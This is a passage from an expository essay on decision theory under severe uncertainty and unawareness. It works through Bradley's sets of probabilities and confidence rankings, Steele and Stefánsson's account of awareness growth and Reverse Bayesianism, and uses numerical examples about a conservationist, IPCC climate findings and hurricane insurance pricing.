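# Severe uncertainty and unawareness in the decision theory of Richard Bradley and of Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson

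## The standard theory and the two assumptions that fail

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will bring about. In its standard form, Bayesian decision theory, the agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, puts a value on each outcome, and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This assumes both that she can list every possibility that matters to her choice and that she can put a precise number on how likely each one is. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), asks what rationality requires of agents who can do neither. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), keep precise probabilities for simplicity and concentrate on agents who cannot list every relevant possibility.

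### The conservationist's choice

Steele and Stefánsson's running example is a conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or she can stay with the status quo and put all her resources into uprooting the cactus by hand. She thinks the only relevant uncertainty is whether the moth will eat the cactus. Her credence that it will is 0.9, where a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1.

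She also needs utilities, which are numbers that represent how much she values each outcome. Steele and Stefánsson don't specify them, so the ones below are only for illustration.

| | Moth eats the cactus (0.9) | Moth does not eat it (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cactus eradicated: 10 | cactus thrives, resources wasted: −5 |
| Status quo | cactus thrives: 0 | cactus thrives: 0 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, and the status quo has 0, so she should release it. The probability is 0.9 in both rows because her choice doesn't affect whether the moth eats prickly pear. The absolute size of the utilities doesn't matter, since doubling them all or adding 3 to each leaves the ranking unchanged. Her credence could also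 be well below 0.9 without changing which option is better, because with these utilities release is better whenever her credence is above one third.

The best-known argument that credences should behave like probabilities, so that 0.9 for one state requires 0.1 for the other, is the Dutch book argument. Suppose she had credences of 0.9 and 0.2 instead, and that her credences fix the prices she will pay for bets. She would then pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the moth eats the cactus, and 20 cents for one that returns a dollar if it does not. Whatever the moth does, she would spend $1.10 and get back only a dollar, because exactly one of the bets will pay out.

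A more ambitious defence uses representation theorems. These are proofs that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of options meet certain conditions (for instance, that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), then she chooses as if maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. In his 2015 draft of the book, Bradley doubts that these conditions are self-evident enough to justify the whole theory, and treats the theorems as one consideration among several.

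Both defences concern whether an agent's judgements are coherent, not whether she has thought of every possibility. An agent with coherent credences is safe from a Dutch book, but her choices may still end in disaster because of a possibility she has overlooked.

### Learning by conditionalisation

The standard theory also covers change of mind. In a second version of the example the conservationist considers whether a drought is coming, and gives it a credence of 0.5. Her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.6 if there is a drought and 0.9 if there is not, which makes 0.75 overall. Her credences in the four combinations are these:

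| | Drought | No drought |
|---|---|---|
| Moth eats the cactus | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Moth does not eat it | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Now she learns that there will be a drought. She strikes out the right-hand column and scales up the remaining values so that they sum to 1. Her new credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. This is conditionalisation. After learning A, her new credence in B equals her old credence in B given A, which is P(A and B) / P(A). Before she gets the news, she can work out that her later credence will be 0.6 or 0.9, with equal chance. The average is 0.75, which is her present credence.

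Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two parts. Write P for the old credences and P_A for the credences after learning A.

- Certainty: P_A(A) = 1. The agent is now sure of what she has learned.
- Rigidity: P_A(B given A) = P(B given A). Her credences conditional on what she has learned stay as they were.

Together these give the full rule. Once A has credence 1, the new credence in B equals the new credence in B given A, which by Rigidity equals the old P(B given A).

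Certainty is the easier of the two parts to give up, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to do without it. If a forecast only raises the conservationist's credence in a drought from 0.5 to 0.8, she can keep her conditional credences of 0.6 and 0.9 and reweight them, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. This method relies on Rigidity, which philosophers have since tried to extend to cases where an agent thinks of something new.

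The case for it rests on a kind of conservatism. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson put the maxim roughly as holding fixed whatever the learning experience does not directly affect. Seamus Bradley, in his review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, finds the same idea behind Richard Bradley's treatment of learning, which is to respond to the evidence and otherwise change as little as possible. Peden (2020), reviewing the same book, thinks Richard Bradley is not entitled to it. Bradley lets an agent be as precise in her beliefs as she pleases, even without evidence to back the precision, so it is unclear why he should forbid her to change her conditional credences on a whim.

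The question is fair, but it no longer has force on one reading of conditionalisation that Steele and Stefánsson mention. Perhaps the rule only describes what it is for credences to be stable through a learning experience. An agent who breaks it is then unstable, which may be bad for her, but she is not irrational. The drawback of this reading is that the rule no longer requires anything of her.

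### Bradley's diagnosis

Bradley regards the standard theory as essentially correct for an agent who is aware of all her options and of every possibility relevant to them, and who has reached precise judgements about how probable and desirable these are. He calls this condition "opinionated equilibrium" and observes that people are rarely in it. When they are not, the theory is "not false, but inapplicable".

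*Imprecise Bayesianism*, the chapter that opens Bradley's treatment of such agents in his 2017 book, gives a longer list of idealisations. The standard agent has consistent attitudes, believes every logical truth and every consequence of her beliefs, is fully aware of the relevant prospects, and has a definite attitude to each of them. Bradley wants to relax all four idealisations to some degree.

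Psychologists and behavioural economists have long done the same to describe how people actually choose. Bradley instead wants a normative theory of how bounded agents ought to reason given their limits. These agents have limited time, skill and imagination but still want to get things right. The theory's principles require only consistency and don't specify what the agent should believe or value.

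Relaxing the standard theory's demands does not simply lower the bar for rationality, because not all of those demands are ideals. Nobody is irrational for having no view on a question that has never come up. A sensible agent also would not try to list every feature of the world before acting, because she would run out of time to choose. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella does well to think about rain and ignore dust storms on Mars. According to Peden, full awareness would be good to have even if rationality does not require it, whereas having a precise opinion about everything does not seem to be even an ideal.

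Bradley also thinks the standard theory takes too narrow a view of what an agent can be uncertain about. It considers only uncertainty about the state of the world, and he adds three other kinds. Evaluative uncertainty is about how good an outcome would be, as when a buyer knows every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari but not how to weigh speed against comfort. Option uncertainty is about what an action would lead to in a given state, as when someone takes an umbrella into the rain and cannot be sure the wind won't turn it inside out. Modal uncertainty is about what is possible, as when an investor suspects that technologies she cannot yet describe will determine her return.

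### A missing number and a missing possibility

Severe uncertainty is uncertainty too great for an agent to settle on one precise probability for each relevant possibility. In Bradley's example, you are waiting for a visitor. If you know roughly when he left and what the traffic is like, you can put reasonable probabilities on his arriving within the next ten minutes or the next half hour. But if you don't know whether he has left, whether he is walking or driving, or whether he means to come at all, you have nothing to base a probability on, even though you know what the possibilities are.

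The conservationist could be in the same position if she knows so little about the moth that she can only place the probability of its eating the cactus between 0.2 and 0.9. With the utilities above, the expected utility of release is then anywhere from −2 to 8.5, and that of the status quo is 0, so she can't decide by maximising expected utility. Bradley responds by representing her beliefs with a set of probability functions.

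A different problem arises if the released moth starts eating native plants and becomes a pest itself. The conservationist had a precise credence for everything on her list, but this possibility was not on it. Suppose she thinks of it, gives it a credence of 0.2, and values any outcome in which the moth becomes a pest at −40. If her other judgements stay the same (whether they should is disputed), the expected utility of release falls to 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 8.5 = −1.2, and the status quo is now better. Any credence above about 0.18 would give the same ranking.

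The example is based on a real case from the 1920s, when Australians released a moth to control the prickly pear. Steele and Stefánsson note that the moth eradicated the cactus. Other pest controls introduced in Australia turned out worse. So the omission may do no harm, but that would be due to luck rather than good reasoning.

The two failures also differ in what the agent can do about them. An agent without a precise probability can tell that she lacks one and knows what to investigate. For example, she can put some moths in a greenhouse with some cactus. She cannot investigate a possibility she has overlooked. Steele and Stefánsson point out that an agent can check whether her preferences are transitive and repair them if they are not, but she cannot check in the same way whether she has overlooked something. At most she can suspect that she has. Bradley's modal uncertainty is this suspicion,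 and many agents who have overlooked something do not have it.

### Awareness and how it grows

Steele and Stefánsson say that an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision now, without further evidence or reflection. This definition is deliberately broad. The Icelanders who built their country's first hydropower plant in 1904 count as unaware, because hardly anyone then knew that burning coal might change the climate, and so they lacked one of the best reasons for building it. Someone who forgets to consider her health when choosing a career also counts as unaware. Steele and Stefánsson argue that, for the purposes of decision making, the line between forgetting a consideration and lacking the relevant science is far from sharp, because a consideration that doesn't come to mind has no influence on the choice in either case.

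Awareness growth means coming to entertain possibilities that one had not considered. It takes two basic forms, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a tenant who wonders whether she will best make ends meet by continuing to rent her flat or by buying one. She has heard that the rent may go up, and at first she considers two states of the world, one in which it rises and one in which it doesn't. With two options, that makes four possibilities.

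Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat, in which case she could not rent it at any price. This is inconsistent with both states she had considered, and growth that adds a possibility inconsistent with all earlier ones is called expansion. She keeps the four old possibilities unchanged and gains two new ones.

Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect what she pays on a mortgage. Interest rates may go up whether the rent rises, the rent stays the same or the landlord sells, so this splits possibilities she had already considered into finer ones instead of adding a new state to her list. Growth of this kind is called refinement. For example, "buy, and the rent rises" becomes "buy, the rent rises and interest rates rise" and "buy, the rent rises and interest rates do not". To keep things simple, Steele and Stefánsson let interest rates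 matter only if she buys, so the three buying possibilities become six and the total is nine.

Whether a new thought refines the agent's states or expands the list of them depends on what she had in mind beforehand, which is not always clear. In the moth example, the thought that the moth might become a pest refines the conservationist's original states if they left that possibility open. If she had implicitly assumed that it would not become a pest, then all her states were pest-free, and the new thought expands the list. Steele and Stefánsson allow both readings. The event in the world is the same on either reading, which is a reason to be wary of any rule that treats expansion and refinement very differently.

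### Why conditionalisation does not apply

To conditionalise on A, the agent needs an old credence in A and an old credence in A together with B. The tenant has no old credence that the landlord will sell, because she had never considered the possibility.

It does not help to say that she had implicitly given the sale a credence of zero, because the formula would require her to divide by zero if she learned that the landlord was selling, and conditionalising on anything else would leave the credence at zero. Suppose that her credences were 0.6 that the rent would rise and 0.4 that it would not, and that she now gives the sale 0.2. Her credences in the two old states must then sum to 0.8. She might scale both down in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32, as a proposal called Reverse Bayesianism requires. Or she might reason that the landlords who sell are mostly those who would otherwise have raised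 the rent, and settle on 0.4 and 0.4. Both answers are coherent, and conditionalisation does not favour either.

Refinement raises the same difficulty in a less obvious way. The tenant has started to consider whether interest rates will rise, but she has not learned whether they will. Conditionalisation is a rule for updating on what one learns, so it does not determine how she should divide her probability of 0.6 for a higher rent between the case where interest rates rise and the case where they do not. Nor does it determine whether the two parts should still add up to 0.6, since she may now realise that higher interest rates could raise landlords' mortgage payments and revise her probability of a higher rent.

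Some philosophers read conditionalisation as a rule about plans, under which the agent should decide now how she will respond to each thing she might learn. This reading does not help either, since she cannot plan for a particular possibility she cannot name.

Bradley concludes in *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of his book, that the classical models deal adequately with only one form of attitude change, the revision of opinions the agent already holds. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, likewise holds that orthodox Bayesianism cannot account for completely new possibilities, because it treats all learning as the updating of prior beliefs. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that the orthodox theory is particularly well suited to awareness growth and that its critics dismiss catch-alls too quickly. Catch-alls are propositions that stand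 for whatever the agent has not yet articulated.

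## Bradley in 2017: sets of probabilities and confidence

To illustrate Bradley's sets of probability functions, suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives her 100 units of utility if an event S occurs and none if it does not, and option B gives her 40 for sure. She thinks the probability of S lies between 0.3 and 0.7 but cannot narrow it down further. The expected utility of A is 100 times the probability of S, so it could be anything from 30 to 70. A is better than B if the probability of S is above 0.4, and worse if it is below.

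### Why a set

Philosophers call such a belief state imprecise credences. Hill (2018) compares the set to a committee in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*. The agent holds a probability judgement only if every member agrees with it. Here all the members agree that S has a probability of at least 0.3, but they disagree about whether S is more likely than not, so the agent has no opinion on that.

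A set can hold more information than a range. Suppose option C pays 100 if another event T occurs, and every function in the set gives T a probability 0.1 lower than that of S. The expected utility of C then runs from 20 to 60. This range overlaps with A's, but A's expected utility is 10 higher than C's on every function, so the agent can firmly prefer A.

The main argument for sets of probabilities concerns evidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, take an example from Karl Popper. You have to give a probability that each of two coins will land heads. You know nothing about one, and you have watched the other land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. One half is a reasonable answer for the coin you have watched, but you have no evidence to support that answer for the unfamiliar coin. You might also prefer to bet on the coin you have watched, but a standard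 agent who gives both coins a probability of one half cannot have that preference.

The philosopher John Broome would stick with expected value even in such cases. Bradley and colleagues quote his advice on climate policy, which is to "do your best with probabilities and values". Critics reply that a policy maker may reasonably refuse to act on guesses she made only because the theory required a number, especially when a lot is at stake.

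Bradley's model also separates two states of mind that the standard theory does not distinguish. Peden calls them equivocation, in which an agent is confident that S is exactly as likely as not and her range is [0.5, 0.5], and ignorance, in which she does not know what to think and her range is wider. The difference affects how she responds to small changes in the options. Someone with a precise credence of 0.4 is indifferent between A and B, and will prefer B if it goes up to 41. The agent with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is not indifferent, because she has no preference either before or after the increase.

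### Preferences with gaps

Sets of probabilities are also a natural model of incomplete preferences. The agent prefers A to a sure 25 and a sure 75 to A, but has no preference between A and a sure 50. Her preferences are coherently extendable if she could fill such gaps to get a complete ranking that meets the standard conditions. Each way of filling them fixes a sure amount worth exactly as much as A, and therefore a probability for S. If that amount is 45, the probability is 0.45. The set contains the probabilities from all acceptable ways of filling the gaps.

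So a rational agent may leave gaps, but it must be possible to fill them without contradiction. Let A* be the reverse bet, which pays 100 if S does not occur. An agent who prefers both A and A* to a sure 60 fails this test. Neither preference is strange on its own, but A is worth more than 60 only if the probability of S is above 0.6, and A* is worth more than 60 only if that probability is below 0.4. Seamus Bradley reports that Richard Bradley treats such non-extendability as a failing distinct from holding contradictory beliefs or failing to draw out the consequences of one's beliefs. These failings differ in seriousness.

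### Forming and withdrawing opinions

Bradley wants to model an agent who can form opinions, withdraw them and suspend judgement as well as revise them. He borrows from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, which can leave out both a sentence and its negation. Bradley replaces these sets of sentences with sets of probability functions.

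In the example, the agent forms an opinion by removing functions from her set. If she comes to think that S is more likely than not, she drops every function that gives S a probability of 0.5 or less. The expected utility of A is then above 50 on every remaining function, so she prefers A to B. She may reach this opinion without new evidence, by working out what her views on related matters imply.

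When she withdraws an opinion, she returns functions to the set. If she had ruled out probabilities below 0.3 because of a survey and then discovers that the survey was unreliable, her range might widen to [0.1, 0.7]. Conditionalising each function in the set could not produce this change, because it never adds a function. She can also suspend judgement. For example, if she held that the probability was 0.5 and then finds that one expert says 0.3 and another says 0.7, she can admit both figures and everything between them.

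It is harder to explain how evidence should make an imprecise agent more precise. Peden gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. The agent's range for the next toss should shrink towards one half, but whether it does depends on how readily the functions in her set move with new evidence. A function that starts at 0.3, with that estimate given the weight of 10 earlier tosses, moves to (3 + 50) / 110, or about 0.48. If the estimate has the weight of 10,000 tosses, the function moves only to (3,000 + 50) / 10,100, or about 0.30. If the set contains functions of both kinds, its range will hardly narrow on the low side. The agent would like to take the slow-moving functions less seriously, but a single set gives her no way to do so, because each function is either in the set or out of it. Bradley's solution is to let the range vary with how much confidence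 the agent requires.

### Choosing with a set

An agent with a set of probabilities also needs a new rule for choosing, and the main proposals give different results in the example. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one function in the set, so she may take either A or B. It rules out a sure 25, which is never best. The maximin rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, ranks options by their lowest expected utility. A third rule ranks them by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities. If w is the weight on the lowest, A is worth 30w + 70(1 − w), or 70 − 40w, which is more than 40 whenever w is below 0.75.

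| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 30 to 70 | 40 | either |
| Maximin | 30 | 40 | B |
| Weight of 0.5 on the lowest | 50 | 40 | A |
| Weight of 0.8 on the lowest | 38 | 40 | B |

The maximin rule's caution differs from pessimism about S. A maximin agent prefers a sure 40 both to A and to the reverse bet A*, although one of the two is certain to pay 100. No single probability for S could produce both preferences, because the expected utilities of A and A* add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more.

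Seamus Bradley finds it odd that Richard Bradley spends most of his chapter on decision making on rules that rank all the options. Under severe uncertainty an agent may have an incomplete ranking. The sets of probabilities were supposed to represent that, but rules like maximin then impose a complete ranking. Seamus Bradley thinks the best we can hope for is a fairly permissive rule that excludes obviously bad options. The agent will still have to choose among the rest, just as she has to choose between options she ranks as equal, where nobody thinks a principle of rationality must settle the choice.

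The example strengthens his objection. To prefer a sure 40 to both A and A*, a standard agent would need a probability for S both below 0.4 and above 0.6. The maximin ranking is therefore not one of the coherent ways of filling in the agent's preferences. If we read it as her preferences, it fails the extendability test that they had to meet.

The best reply is that these rules tell her how to choose when her preferences don't settle the matter, and don't describe what she prefers. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, allows for this by treating preferences as indeterminate when the agent's confidence is lower than the decision requires. He then asks separately how she should choose, and one of his strategies is to rely only on the beliefs in which she is confident enough. A merely permissive rule also has a practical drawback. It would let her sell A for 31, which is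 the better option if the probability of S is 0.3, and then buy it back for 69, which is the better option if the probability is 0.7. She would lose 38 for certain. An agent who ranks options by their lowest expected utility would sell A for 31 but would not buy it back for 69.

This reply justifies adopting a ranking rule as a policy, but it does not show that rationality requires any particular rule. An agent who gives the worst case a weight of 0.5 is no less rational than one who gives it all the weight, and to that extent Seamus Bradley is right.

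### Confidence and stakes

All of these rules leave open which functions should be in the set. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, describes the choice as a compromise between specificity and robustness. Adding functions to the set makes the agent's estimates less likely to be wrong but also less precise, and they may become so vague that a cautious rule recommends doing almost nothing.

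In the last chapter of his book, Bradley takes up an approach in which the set of probabilities an agent uses varies with the decision. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, worked it out in detail, building on a maxim that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence an agent needs in a belief before relying on it. The agent has several nested sets, which Hill calls a confidence ranking. She is more confident in a judgement that holds throughout a large set than in one that holds only throughout a small set. A cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes. She works out how much is at stake and applies a rule such as maximin to the set assigned to that level.

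Suppose our agent's best estimate is that the probability of S lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but she is confident only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She uses the narrow set when the stakes are low and the wide set when they are high. In this example, the high-stakes decision has the payoffs of the low-stakes decision multiplied by 1,000.

| Stakes | Probability of S | Lowest expected utility of A | Value of B | Choice |
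|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 to 0.55 | 45 | 40 | A |
| High | 0.3 to 0.7 | 30,000 | 40,000 | B |

The approach also preserves some of the incompleteness that Seamus Bradley wanted to protect. When little is at stake, the agent uses the narrow set and definitely prefers A, which is better on every probability function in that set, so even a permissive rule selects it. The agent loses this preference when the stakes rise, because A is better on some functions in the wide set and worse on others, and a permissive rule then allows both options.

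A more obvious way to represent confidence is to put a numerical weight on each probability function. If the agent gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7 and averages the expected utilities, A is worth 50. She would get the same value from a single probability of 0.5, so she is back to the standard theory and can no longer prefer the familiar coin. The "smooth" model of the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji avoids this by transforming the expected utilities before averaging them. If the transformation is a square root, A is worth about as much as a sure 47.9. But both methods need exact weights, whereas Hill's sets need only an order. Bradley and colleagues ask why someone who cannot form precise probabilities would find it easier to form precise weights over them.

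Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, extends the idea to learning. He proposes that an agent who gets new evidence should keep the conditional beliefs in which she is more confident and give up those in which she is less confident. This addresses the problem of stubborn functions, since an agent with little confidence in them can drop them rather than let them keep her range of probabilities wide.

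### Should larger payoffs reverse a choice?

Expected utility theory does not allow the reversal in the example, and neither does maximin if the set stays fixed, since multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves both rankings unchanged.

Hill defends the reversal with the case of a regional governor. Experts tell him that the probability of fumes from a proposed factory reaching nearby maize fields is at most 1 in 100,000. They disagree somewhat, but he thinks the figure is representative and approves the factory. The project falls through, and he is asked to approve genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability of pollen reaching the nearby fields is the same, but he thinks the possible benefits and harms are 1,000 times greater, so he is no longer willing to rely on the estimate.

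Hill gives a numerical example with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays him $10,000 if he draws a blue ball and costs him $1 million if he draws a red one. Its expected value is at least $9,989.90 if he trusts his advisers, but could be as low as −$100 if he relies only on what he knows for sure. He may reasonably trust them here and accept. The large bet pays $10 million for a blue ball and costs $1 billion for a red one. If he relies only on what he knows for sure, its expected value could be as low as −$100,000, and he may reasonably decline.

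Utilities have no natural unit, so changing the unit for all of the governor's decisions would make no difference. If we multiplied all their utilities by 1,000, his threshold for high stakes would be multiplied too. The maize decision, however, has larger consequences than the factory decision on the same scale. He is equally confident in the estimate in both decisions, but the maize decision requires more confidence than he has.

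A more serious objection concerns what counts as one decision. Suppose our agent has to choose between A and B 1,000 times, and the outcome of every choice depends on the same event S. If she considers each choice separately, she will take A every time. Together these bets pay 100,000 if S occurs and nothing otherwise. This is the large bet she would refuse if someone offered it all at once. She can avoid this by treating the series as one decision, but Hill's maxim gives no rule for when to do so.

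Her choice also depends on how she measures stakes. In the model Hill studies most closely, he measures them by the worst consequence an option could have. The worst outcome of A is 0 however much we multiply the payoffs, so on this measure the stakes never rise and the choice never reverses. For the choice to reverse, she needs another measure, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

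### Confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, already reports uncertainty in a form that resembles Hill's. Its authors express probabilities in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. They can also rate their confidence on a five-point scale that reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The standard theory gives these confidence ratings no role, but Bradley and colleagues show how decision makers could use them.

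Their example is climate sensitivity, how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's fifth report found with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The report found with only medium confidence that a figure above 6°C was very unlikely, meaning a probability of at most 0.1. Bradley and colleagues treat such findings as describing nested sets of probability distributions. In an invented ranking that fits the published findings, the probability of more than 6°C is at most 0.1 at medium confidence and at most 0.2 at high confidence. Someone designing a sea wall to protect a city might then need to plan for a probability of 0.2.

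The IPCC did not publish that second figure. Bradley and colleagues found no case of IPCC authors assessing the same range at two levels of confidence, and they recommend that authors do so where they can. An author who reports only one level has already decided how much precision to give up for confidence, which is partly a value judgement that belongs to the reader. Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025) lists findings from the sixth report that still have only one level of confidence for each range. The IPCC judged it likely, with high confidence, that climate sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely, with medium confidence, that it is below 5°C.

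Bradley and colleagues admit that some people may find one consequence of the model implausible. An author who has high confidence in each of two probability judgements must have high confidence in both together, because both hold throughout the same set. This seems harmless with two judgements, but a sensible author might be confident in each of a hundred judgements and still suspect that at least one is wrong.

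*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, asks what the probability distributions are supposed to represent. If they are estimates of objective chances, the model makes sense but doesn't fit climate science, where the spread in estimates comes mostly from incomplete knowledge. If they are the authors' own credences given all the evidence, very few such distributions exist, and there is no principled way to rank them. Confidence also can't be the weight of evidence behind a distribution, since the distributions would all draw on the same evidence.

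In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a comment that also recommends against their proposal. They defend giving up precision to gain confidence, and attribute opposition to "an overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They add that they aren't committed to any one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its sixth report.

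They are right about the trade-off. Anyone can be more confident that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 than that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, without any new evidence. The weight of evidence determines how wide a range must be to reach a given level of confidence. But leaving the procedure open also leaves open how scientists should decide which distributions belong in which set.

### Pricing hurricane insurance

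Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) address that question for an insurer in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. Insurers buy hurricane forecasts from modelling companies, one of which combines 13 models that sometimes rest on incompatible assumptions. The usual method averages the models' results, giving more weight to the models that best reproduce past hurricanes. But the main database contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major hurricanes, so it is hard to tell which models are best. Averaging also hides how much the models disagree.

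Their example is a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve, at a cost of 5% a year, so the lowest acceptable price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. In ten invented models, the probability of a strike ranges from 0.0061 to 0.0092. The weighted average is 0.0072, so the price is $5,720. Some underwriters distrust such averages and raise them by a rough factor. Doubling the probability, for example, would raise the price to $6,440.

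To apply the confidence approach, Roussos and colleagues start from the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, and add the others one at a time. The range from the first five models, 0.0068 to 0.0076, is the narrowest that counts as medium confidence. This contract would be the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so they set the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a moderately cautious insurer, these stakes require medium confidence. The maximin rule then uses the probability that is worst for the insurer, 0.0076, which gives a price of $5,760.

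| Method | Probability used | Price of one contract | Price each if 20 contracts share the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 | $970 |
| Confidence approach | 0.0076 | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| Doubled average | 0.0144 | $6,440 | $1,690 |

Roussos and colleagues conclude that the confidence approach guards against uncertainty at a much lower cost than doubling the average. The figures illustrate the method but don't test it against actual losses, and they depend on where the insurer draws the lines between levels. If stakes of 0.75 had called for high confidence, the insurer would have used 0.0091 and charged $5,910. The approach improves on doubling by requiring the insurer to state its reasons and apply them to its other contracts.

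### Who decides how cautious to be

In Bradley's 2024 paper, scientists determine the confidence ranking, because how far a range must widen to warrant more confidence depends on the evidence. The decision maker determines how much confidence she needs, because that depends on her aims and values. Hill counts this separation as an advantage of his theory. Under the ordinary maximin rule, a wide set alone does not show whether the agent knows little or is very cautious.

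For an individual, the stakes depend on her own preferences, and the level of caution depends on her own attitude to uncertainty. An insurance company can set its level of caution as a matter of policy, and companies with different levels can benefit from trading with each other. In Bradley's example, a cautious insurer that takes three rival loss estimates seriously needs about $10 million in reserve to keep its risk of ruin below 0.2%. A reinsurer that relies on one of the estimates needs $8 million, so it can take on the extreme losses more cheaply.

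Governments have a harder task, because climate policy affects people in different places and generations who would not agree on how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues say that the level should reflect all these people's attitudes, but they do not say how to combine attitudes that conflict. They suggest consulting policy makers before the IPCC begins its work.

Peden's complaint about arbitrary precision also applies to an agent's caution. She can claim to be very cautious if she wants to choose B, or not very cautious if she wants A. Roussos and colleagues answer that cautiousness is an attitude that persists from one decision to the next. This helps only if she settles her level of caution before she sees which option it leads to.

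Even a very cautious agent may find that none of her sets is wide enough. Climate and hurricane models share many assumptions, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Roussos and colleagues accept that even the full range of the models' results may then deserve only low confidence, and that an agent with a lot at stake must use a wider range, in the extreme case from 0 to 1. Widening the range helps if the models have missed something that affects an event the agent is already considering, such as a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale. It does not help if she has not thought of the event, because none of her probability functions assigns it a probability.

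## How beliefs should change when new possibilities appear, 2013 to 2026

Suppose it occurs to the conservationist that the moth might become a pest, and she gives this a credence of 0.15. She must then decide how to revise her old credences, which were 0.9 that the moth would eat the cactus and 0.1 that it would not. If she keeps the 9 to 1 ratio for a moth that does not become a pest, the expected utility of release is 0.15 × (−40) + 0.85 × 8.5, or about 1.2, and she should still release it. But thinking of this possibility may also remind her how little she knows about the moth's diet. If the ratio drops to 7 to 3, the expected utility of releasing a moth that does not become a pest is only 5.5. The expected utility of release is then about −1.3, and she should go on uprooting the cactus by hand.

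### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal is that she should keep the ratio. It comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who named it Reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked within a particular model of choice, and Steele and Stefánsson restate their rule in general terms. Write P for the agent's credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ for her credences afterwards. Take any two basic propositions A and B (basic meaning free of "not", "and" and "or") that she was already aware of, that are inconsistent with each other, and that each had a credence above zero. Then:

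P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose an agent has credences of 0.5 in sunny weather tomorrow and 0.5 in cloudy weather. She then realises that it might be misty instead, and gives that 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio between her old credences, so sunny and cloudy get 0.4 each. The rule gets its name because conditionalisation would take her back to 0.5 and 0.5 if she later learned that it will not be misty. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get, so she could equally have given mist 0.3 and the other two 0.35 each.

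Both restrictions on A and B are necessary. "Sunny" and "not sunny" also started at 0.5 each, and if their ratio had to stay the same, sunny could not fall to 0.4. The restriction to inconsistent propositions matters when an agent divides up the possibilities in more than one way. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example gives probability 0.6 to a higher rent and 0.6 to noisy neighbours. When she realises that the landlord may sell, the probability of a higher rent falls to 0.48, but she has no reason to change her mind about the neighbours. The ratio between the two therefore changes without any mistake on her part.

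Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume that when an agent becomes aware of new consequences, her preferences conditional on the old states do not change. In an earlier version of the paper (Karni and Vierø 2010), they also assume that her ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts she is considering. Someone who is indifferent between winning $10 if it is sunny and winning $10 if it is cloudy should then still be indifferent after she thinks of mist, so her credences in sun and cloud must remain equal.

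### Bradley's argument from conservatism

Bradley is conservative about learning, and he reaches much the same rule by extending that conservatism to awareness growth. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) explains his view using Bradley's own weather example. Someone has a credence of 0.2 that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, and then realises that it might or might not be humid. Bradley thinks that finding her categories too coarse gives her no reason to change her credences in them, so she should divide the 0.2 between humid and not humid. If she instead thinks of mist, a possibility she had left out, some of her credences have to fall, but she can keep the relations between them.

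Bradley's counterpart to the Rigidity half of conditionalisation preserves the agent's credences conditional on the old range of possibilities. He calls this rigid extension, and Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity. Let T be the narrowest proposition, in the agent's new state of awareness, that covers everything she used to think possible. Then for every old proposition A:

P⁺(A given T) = P(A)

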